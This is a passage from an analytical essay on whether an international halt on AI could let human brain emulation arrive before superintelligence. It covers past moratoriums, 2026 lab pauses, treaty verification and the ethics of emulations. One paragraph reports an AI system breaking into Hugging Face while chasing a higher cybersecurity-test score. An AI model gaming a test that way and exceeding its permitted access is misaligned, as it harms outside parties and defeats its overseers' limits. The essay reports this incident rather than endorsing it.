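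Uncertainty about the average life also changes the result. Suppose a moratorium is equally likely to be fragile, with an average life of 5 years, or durable, with an average life of 50. Putting the overall average of 27.5 years into the formula gives a 52 per cent chance of lasting 18 years, but calculating the two cases separately and averaging the results gives only 36 per cent. However, a moratorium that had already lasted 18 years would almost certainly be durable, so its prospects would be much better than at the start.

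A late halt might be most fragile in its first few months. Developers would know they were close to superintelligence, inspectors would have had little time to prepare, and a company or government that cheated might need only a short period of secret work to finish.

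## The record of attempts to hold back a technology

Superintelligence would have to be delayed by at least 18 years for emulation to come first, unless the halt began only once AI could do most scientific research. People have held technologies back for that long before, but mostly ones that offered little profit or military advantage. AI offers a great deal of both, and its developers' pauses have so far lasted only weeks.

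### Restraint in biology

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The request covered experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. It had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows scientists complied. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with voluntary safety rules that still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, then relaxed them over the following years as the risks came to look smaller.

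MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty against superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The paper cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists may agree to restrict their own research. Asilomar is weak evidence that they would accept a long halt, because the scientists gave up only a few experiments and expected to resume them soon. They also had little money at stake, since Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976.

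Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. Nineteen European countries signed a binding ban in January 1998, and many countries have since passed their own, though the United States has no federal law against cloning people. In the 29 years since Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person has been born.

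It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the bans, since few people wanted a cloned child. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, and infertile couples had safer options. Related research continued legally. An American team made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person would probably be much easier now than in 1997. Governments could not agree on whether a worldwide treaty should also ban cloning embryos for research, so the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005.

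Restraint on heritable gene editing, which makes changes that a child can pass on, lasted less than three years. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that using it to create babies would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had used forged ethics documents, and several American scientists who knew of his plans did not make them public. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

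| Technology | Profit at stake | Military value | Ease of detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little at the time | Some, for biological weapons | Low |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Little | Almost none | Low until a birth |
| Heritable gene editing, since 2015 | Little so far | Little | Low until a birth |
| Advanced AI | Very large | Very large | High for big data centres, low for research |

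States that saw military value in biology behaved differently from the scientists at Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme that used the new genetic techniques. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

AI is easier to police than biology in one respect, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. But a violation would be much harder to recover from. Most scientists kept observing the norm against gene-editing babies after He Jiankui broke it, whereas a single breach might end a moratorium on superintelligence.

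### Pauses in AI so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched his own AI company that year.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban with no fixed term, to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement had no legal force, and development continued.

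AI companies began to discuss slowing down in 2026. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written about algorithms, doubted that the company meant it. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank.

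OpenAI paused its training that summer after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause. The dilemma is that every laboratory might prefer a general slowdown, but each gains by carrying on while its rivals slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made further commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses.

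On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the most specific pause so far. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

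Six weeks without pretraining delays superintelligence by less than six weeks, because research continues on existing models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Such a wait would probably achieve more than the pause in pretraining, because it would slow every round of the cycle in which AI helps build better AI. But *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers would meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

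| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| All deliberate slowing, by forecast | AI at the level of top human experts | Median of about 4 months |

The first three estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent evidence. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 or more for any of these measures to produce an 18-year delay.

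The last row comes from a panel of professional forecasters at the Swift Centre. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, reports that the panel put the chance of a delay of a year or more at 19 per cent. Estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, which implies a roughly 3 to 15 per cent chance of a two-year delay. The forecasters thought a longer slowdown would need government intervention, probably after AI had caused a catastrophe.

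Governments can act faster than companies can reach an agreement. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The episode shows that the US government can take a finished model off the market for a short time, but stopping research in laboratories around the world for decades is a much larger task.

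Talks between the United States and China have not yet produced limits on either side. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November the two presidents met in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The channel could help build trust, but neither government has publicly agreed to stop training any AI system.

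### How a long halt would be enforced

Arms-control treaties are a better model for a long halt than the biological moratoriums, because they restrained states that wanted the weapons. Their record is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, but Japan withdrew and it lapsed in 1936. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted until the United States left in 2019. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons. Scher and colleagues regard even one unauthorised superintelligence as comparable to a large nuclear war, so a halt would need a treaty that works better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

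An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues describe what inspectors would do in much more detail. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto any decision.

Countries would first have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. They would register the chips' locations and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print them.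 Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find.

The treaty would also ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limits on chips and training complement each other, because 16 H100s working at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

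Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing, since companies could keep running existing AI models. They would install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a model but not for training one. Chips that report their own use might eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

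Further rules would restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to identify. But a researcher with a new idea needs far less equipment than a company training a large model, and the Soviet weapons programme shows how long a government can hide scientists' work.

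This plan suited the AI of 2025 better than that of late 2026. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people used existing models, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. In the 2026 letter, AI company employees said that leading companies were close to that point. A halt that began when AI could do most scientific research would therefore be the hardest to inspect, though it would need the shortest delay.

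RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, compares seven approaches to AI in a strategy summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. In one, the United States pursues a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds. In another, called deterrence, it stops its own most advanced work and uses every means, including destruction if necessary, to prevent foreign programmes. RAND recommends neither for now. It advises the government to build tools for verifying an agreement, prepare for emergencies and keep its options open, because nobody knows whether countries can cooperate on restraint or suppress a programme that breaks the rules. These steps would make a later halt more practical, but AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

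Countries might also deter one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, in the hope that the threat will stop anyone from trying. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) combines deterrence with a deal. In its scenario, the world makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up and enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction" that helps to delay superintelligence until 2040.

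Such threats would have to stay believable for as long as emulation took to develop. A government might hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over an ambiguous research project, and an attack could start a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival would overtake them.

### Better algorithms and the limits on computing

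A limit on calculations becomes weaker as programmers learn to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen threefold each year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(T) = C₀ ÷ g^T

after T years. With g at 3, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without permission. After 18 years it would take one H100 about three seconds. The trend could hardly continue for that long, but it shows why limits on chips cannot support a long halt by themselves.

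To keep that model above the 10²² line for the whole of a halt, the research restrictions would have to hold g below 100^(1/T).

| Length of halt | Human emulation date it allows for, if superintelligence was due in 2030 | Fastest yearly gain the limits could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None of the published dates | 2.5 times |
| 18 years | 2048 | 1.29 times |
| 34 years | 2064 | 1.14 times |
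| 95 years | 2125 | 1.05 times |

The governing body could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, but eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. Algorithms also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt might give inspectors little warning.

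For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware, even though they think restricting research is normally a bad idea. *AI 2040* would instead make all AI research public. This would make secret projects easier to spot and reduce any one company's lead, but it would also give everyone the methods to build powerful AI on fewer chips.

### Whether a cap on AI would block emulation

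Limits designed to stop superintelligence could easily stop emulation too. Running one human emulation would take about 20,000 chips, 1,250 times as many as in the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, so the project would need permission to use them.

Permission to run an emulation might be hard to get because a working emulation learns. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters through gradient-based "or other search/learning methods". An emulation's connection strengths are parameters that change with experience, so inspectors could reasonably count its ordinary thinking as training. If it performed 10¹⁷ operations a second, an invented figure 100 times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain's cognitive work, it would pass the 10²² threshold for needing approval in 28 hours and reach the outright ban at 10²⁴ in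 less than four months. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, it would still need approval within four months but would not reach the ban for about 32 years.

Slow connections between chips would be a more practical obstacle. An emulation's chips have to exchange signals at every step, so connections too slow for AI training might also be too slow for emulation.

The research rules would cause further delays. Scher and colleagues list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields the treaty might later restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The proposed ban on more efficient AI chips would also block one of the main ways emulation could become cheaper.

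An exception could remove most of these obstacles. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body approve larger training runs for safe purposes such as medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Their rules already allow AI for specific scientific uses, which should cover software that traces neurons. Governments could add one monitored facility for emulation, with fast connections and no limit on how long a model could learn. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody used the same chips to train an AI or to enlarge the emulated cortex into something no longer human. They could compare the model with a registered brain scan, but that check would become less useful as learning changed the emulation's connections.

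### Whether a ban would cover fast, copied emulations

Most proposals to stop superintelligence don't mention emulation, so whether they would cover it depends on their definitions. Scher and colleagues define AI by what a system can do, such as plan, learn and act, and make no exception for one copied from a brain, so an emulated person would be an AI under the treaty they propose. They define superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". One emulation running at human speed would presumably be no more dangerous than the person it was copied from, but a million fast copies might meet the definition if the treaty counted them as one system.

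A second rule in their draft makes this less important in practice. Any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an emulation project that exceeded those limits without approval would break the treaty, even if the emulated person was harmless.

Definitions based on ability leave more room for argument. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". An emulation of an ordinary engineer running at five times human speed would finish work sooner but make the same mistakes, so it might not qualify. Bostrom counts a sufficiently fast emulation as a speed superintelligence. The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence without mentioning emulation, and its supporters could disagree in good faith about whether the ban covers it, as governments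 did over cloned embryos. RAND's moratorium option would set thresholds for AI development, and its effect on emulation would depend on what those thresholds measured.

If the ban exempted emulations, a country could try to reach superintelligence by copying and speeding up people, and brain-inspired AI projects could describe themselves as emulation research. If the ban limited the number or speed of emulations, it would remove much of the extra research time that was supposed to make emulation useful. Governments could instead license a few fast emulations to work on alignment and limit all others. Scher and colleagues' draft contains no such licence, and governments would have to agree on who ran the emulations and which people to copy.

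### Who would pay for emulation, and who would defect

A halt on AI would not automatically create an emulation programme. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the restrictions would end once alignment research had a record of success and governments had brought other dangers under control. If that happened after ten years, the treaty would have succeeded and superintelligence could still arrive before emulation. A government that wanted emulation first would have to pursue it as a separate aim and keep funding it.

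Private investors would have little reason to finance whole brain emulation, because an emulation's labour would cost far more than a professional's, and a ban on better chips would keep it that way. Medical funders might continue to pay for brain maps, but not for the computers to run an emulation. That leaves governments and a few very rich donors. Governments might pay in the hope of copying their best scientists or officers, which would alarm their rivals. A joint US-Chinese project would therefore probably be easier to reconcile with a treaty than two national ones.

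The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, is a model for staffing such a project. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for unemployed AI researchers. If a halt put 10,000 people out of work and one in 20 moved to emulation, the field would roughly double in size. Their skills in software and large computer systems would be useful, though few would know how to preserve or scan a brain. They would also be the people best able to turn a discovery about the cortex into a new kind of AI.

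The temptation to break a halt would be much greater than with cloning. Suppose a government would gain G from a secret AI project that succeeded and lose L if inspectors caught it, which they would do with probability q. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − q) × G > q × L,  which means  q < G ÷ (G + L).

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need to catch just over half of all secret projects for cheating to be a net loss on average. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90 per cent.

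Leaders who believed that a superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else would see nothing to gain from building one. Scher and colleagues rely on leaders coming to believe this, but concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Amodei, whose company has gone further than most in delaying its own work, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

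Countries outside the agreement could also end it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US halt alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary and wants the United States to pause AI research immediately while it negotiates. If China refused a deal, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. That would be a sensible way to gain time for safety research, but China's progress would limit the delay, even if emulation needed longer.

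The incentive to abandon a delay in AI development could grow as emulation drew near. A country losing the emulation race would expect its rival to have thousands of fast, loyal emulated researchers within a few years, and might restart its AI programme to avoid being left behind. Sharing the emulation project would reduce that fear, but the partners would most need to trust the arrangement when the emulation was finished, because one of them could then gain the most by taking it for itself.

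## Ethical arguments for and against choosing the order

Even if everyone complied with a halt long enough for emulation to arrive first, many people might die whom a safe superintelligence could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, about 1.1 billion people would die during an 18-year delay, and about 2.1 billion during the 34 years implied by Sandberg's median date. Whether a delay could be justified depends largely on how much safer it made superintelligence and on how much weight future generations deserve. Emulation also has moral drawbacks.

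### The cost to people alive today

Suppose that a safe superintelligence would save everyone then alive and an unsafe one would kill everyone. If the risk today is p, launching now saves a share 1 − p of the present population. If a share d of those people die during a delay that lowers the risk to q, launching later saves (1 − d)(1 − q). People alive today gain from waiting only if

q < 1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 − d).

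The table applies this to 8.2 billion people, with deaths staying at 62 million a year.

| AI risk without a delay | Risk must fall below this in 18 years | Risk must fall below this in 34 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No fall is enough | No fall is enough |
| 30% | 19% | 6% |
| 80% | 77% | 73% |

If launching superintelligence immediately carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster, more people would die during a delay than the launch would be expected to kill. Someone who thinks disaster is likely would need only a slight improvement in the odds to justify waiting. The calculation overstates how many deaths delay would cause, since even a perfect cure for ageing would take years to reach everyone.

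Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops the same comparison in more detail, likening superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases the average number of years people have left when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The limit falls to 33 per cent if superintelligence would add only 20 years.

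His next model lets people choose when to launch. If p₀ is the initial risk, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that is negative. Some of the results also apply a 3 per cent discount, which values each year of life a little less the later it comes.

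| Initial risk | Risk falls 10% a year | The same, discounted | Risk falls 1% a year | The same, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | No wait |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | No wait | 29 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 14.3 years | 76 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 35.5 years | 97 years |

If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, 18 years is too long to wait even for someone who starts out almost certain of doom. Longer waits make sense only when the risk is high and progress is slow. The waits shrink if superintelligence would make life better as well as longer. If life would be twice as good, a 29-year wait disappears and a 76-year wait falls to 27 years.

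However, the model overstates how many people would die during a fairly short wait. A constant death rate of one in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are young enough to have a low risk of dying. With the actual rate of about 0.76 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 20 years instead of 9.4. That is too long, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, so the best wait in that case is probably between the two figures. An 18-year delay then looks much less excessive. One version of the paper says it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while another says this is only "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

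Bostrom favours a late pause, based on his more elaborate models. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test a real AGI, so he recommends reaching that point quickly and then waiting before full deployment. Across eight scenarios with a fixed time until AGI, the best pause ranges from zero to 6.3 years. This range would allow a halt of one to five years in which AI did most of the work on emulation, but not an 18-year halt that began earlier.

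Medical progress would reduce the risk of dying during a long delay. Bostrom calculates that if people knew age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at less risk to their lives than a ten-year wait carries now. Allowing narrow medical AI during a halt might therefore reduce that risk.

Emulation could also save some people. In *Uploading the Mind*, Choi quotes Sandberg's remark that it would offer "an option to escape biology and mortality", provided an emulation continues the original person's life. But at $350 million a year for each emulation, almost nobody could afford it. Preserving the brains of people who died during the delay would cost far less, though most neuroscientists in the 2024 survey doubted that a preserved brain would be enough to recover long-term memories.

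In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the conclusion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to gain from rejuvenation, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. When a critic objected that the model assumes away most moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied in the paper's discussion that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible moral view, and that he would not endorse it as the whole. The reply is fair, but it means that the waiting times in his tables are not recommendations.

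### The cost to future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had reached a very different answer by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, loses the potential for more than ten trillion biological lives, or 10²⁹ lives if people ran on computers. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

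At this exchange rate, an 18-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in 55 million. Yet the argument does not favour emulation first, because a change of order that raised the total risk by the same amount would cancel the benefit, and nobody can estimate the risks even to within several percentage points.

Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the gains from safety research. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer raise the chance of success by more than a year of other existential risks would lower it. Binder was surprised to find that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for people concerned only with their own survival to accept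 a higher risk.

Many people distrust reasoning that weighs 10²⁹ imaginary lives against a billion real ones. In *Replication Ethics*, an essay on emulated lives, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2019) observes that someone can reject this arithmetic and still think extinction uniquely bad. He notes that many people consider extinction much worse than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, while probably far fewer think people must settle the universe as fast as they can. Someone who holds the first view but not the second could support a long delay, but would want good evidence that it made extinction less likely.

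### Suffering on the way to a human emulation

Researchers would emulate animals before people, and nobody knows whether an emulated mouse could feel pain. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of Sandberg's talk, explains that an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one. Sandberg favors this caution even though the emulated mouse might be nothing but numbers in a computer.

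Virtual animals could eventually replace living ones in laboratory experiments. But developing accurate emulations would probably require experiments on living animals first, as Gizmodo reported from another of Sandberg's talks. His principle also gives less guidance about faulty emulations, because an error in a virtual mouse's learning rule might put it in a state that no living mouse has ever been in. A project that stopped whenever this seemed possible would take longer, so it would need a longer halt on AI.

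Bradley and Saad describe what might happen to the first human emulation. In their scenario, AI causes catastrophes in the 2030s and governments ban any system more advanced than the best model of 2030. In 2080, a company that has emulated only flies, mice and monkeys combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers to create a human emulation called Emma. She is incoherent at first and goes through something like dreaming or psychosis before she can think clearly. Engineers then stage false escapes to see whether she would harm people, and when she chooses badly they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again.

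Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her work, confines her, holds back her abilities and denies her any say in the rules she lives under. There may be further harms that no biological human could imagine.

The scale of the scenario is unrealistic for a first emulation. One stage of testing fits ten million years of Emma's time into just under two real years. If each copy ran at five times human speed, this would require about a million copies and 20 billion chips. A real project would therefore harm far fewer people at first, but it would still need to justify deceiving or deleting even one of them.

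One justification is that Emma's life is good for her overall. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company would pay to make it so, and argue that later pleasure would not undo an earlier wrong, especially if a different copy enjoyed it. A stronger defence is that mistreating a few emulations would be a lesser evil than letting AI kill billions of people. Bradley and Saad reply that people have committed many atrocities for a supposed greater good, so anyone making this claim should meet a very high standard of proof. The case for emulation does not yet meet that standard, since nobody has shown that putting emulation first would lower the total risk.

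### What a volunteer can agree to

Emulating one informed volunteer would avoid some of Emma's treatment, because a faithful copy would start with a settled character and know why people were testing it. But the volunteer would have to be dead before the scan, which destroys the brain. Someone who thinks the emulation would be the same person would see this as similar to risky surgery, while someone who doesn't would see it as closer to donating a body to science.

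*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) suggests accepting only volunteers between 21 and 65 and giving them a training period in which they can reconsider. It also suggests excluding the researchers and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. The age range suits a harmless scan better than a destructive one. It selects people in their mental prime, who have the most years to lose, and excludes many of the dying people for whom choosing a destructive scan would be easiest to defend.

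They also compare the first upload with donors to the Human Genome Project, who could not withdraw their DNA sequences once these were public. An emulation would be even harder to withdraw, because switching it off might amount to killing someone.

Consent is weakest for the copies of an emulated person. A copy would remember volunteering, but the original person could not have known what it would be like to live as one of a thousand duplicates, and the copy might change its mind within an hour. No one can give informed consent to a test that works only if the subject is deceived. Governments could give every copy the right to refuse work, but an operator could restore the copy to the moment before it refused and ask again in a different way.

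*Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper, raises the question of what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running. Kent considers a computer that runs exactly the same conscious life N times. If this is worth no more than running it once, deleting an exact duplicate may destroy nothing of value. But Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences, so repeating a painful test would double the pain.

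The puzzle would not affect most working copies. Unlike Kent's emulations, which are sealed off from the world, they would begin to differ as soon as they received different information, and deleting one would then destroy memories that no other copy had. The puzzle would matter when engineers restored a saved emulation and repeated a test with identical inputs, a natural way to look for faults.

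### Who would control the first emulations

An emulation would depend for its existence on whoever ran its computer. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares this to a child with an implant that lets one other person kill it or change its brain chemistry, and so its personality. Creating such a child would be acceptable if everyone always acted justly, but monstrous in a world of sadists. Chomanski argues that in the real world, whether it is acceptable depends on institutions, and he thinks competing centres of power would protect emulations better than a central monopoly.

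His conclusion raises a problem for a moratorium, under which governments might allow emulation only at a single monitored facility. An emulation with a complaint would have nowhere else to go. Inspectors from rival countries could provide some protection, but their job would be to look for forbidden AI, and they might have little reason to defend an emulation against both governments.

A ban on owning emulations would not be enough to make them free. An emulation that left its employer would still need thousands of chips and could hardly earn enough to rent them. Without a right to computing time, it would have to accept whatever work its operator offered or stop running.

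Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first upload to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have". They expect the upload to become superintelligent, and want humanity to choose together, though not by popular election. Their ideal candidate is a happy, benevolent and competent researcher who dislikes conflict and has little interest in power. Careful selection would be better than copying whoever paid for the project. But ambitious candidates could learn to give the answers that would get them chosen, and Feygin and colleagues do not specify who would decide if countries disagreed.

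A few copied people could dominate others through their position, for example if they advised a government on superintelligence and nobody else could check their work. They probably would not dominate by numbers at first, because the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations.

The number of emulations would matter more as chips became cheaper. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software can reproduce quickly and exactly when hardware is available. If every copy of a person could vote, one person with enough computers could outvote a country, but denying all copies the vote would exclude people with the same interests as other adults. Giving each original person's copies one shared vote would prevent anyone from winning elections by copying themselves, but it would treat copies who had lived apart for decades as a single citizen.

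### Whether putting AI first avoids the problem

De novo AI may deserve moral consideration too. Bradley and Saad apply the same ten challenges to advanced successors of today's language models, because aligning them would probably also involve deception, confinement and destroying earlier versions. They argue that Emma's treatment would need a justification even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that she had interests comparable to a human's. They make a similar argument for AI systems that might plausibly have interests, so they do not need to prove that such systems are conscious.

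An emulation is more likely than an AI system to be able to suffer, but there could be far more AI systems. If companies ran 100 million AI systems, an invented number, and each had a 1 per cent chance of being able to suffer, the expected number able to suffer would be a million. For two thousand emulations with a 50 per cent chance each, it would be a thousand. The comparison is crude, because nobody knows how to count AI systems or whether their chances are anywhere near 1 per cent, but it shows that having AI arrive first could easily be worse for digital minds.

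Developing emulations first would not spare those AI systems, however. The moratorium would probably leave weaker AI in use, and more advanced AI would follow later, so emulations would be an additional group at risk. Having emulations first might help AI systems if laws written to protect emulations were later extended to AI. Bradley and Saad also think people can judge the interests of emulations more impartially now, while nobody depends on their labour. But they recommend delaying any AI that merits moral consideration, including emulations, until people have resolved these problems. This supports a moratorium on AI, but not using it to develop a human emulation sooner.

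### Who may decide for everyone

Without a deliberate policy, a few companies and governments will decide the order by default. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described a danger they called the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups can each act alone, the most optimistic will go ahead even when the others rightly think it unwise. If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, by which each group gives weight to what the others would decide.

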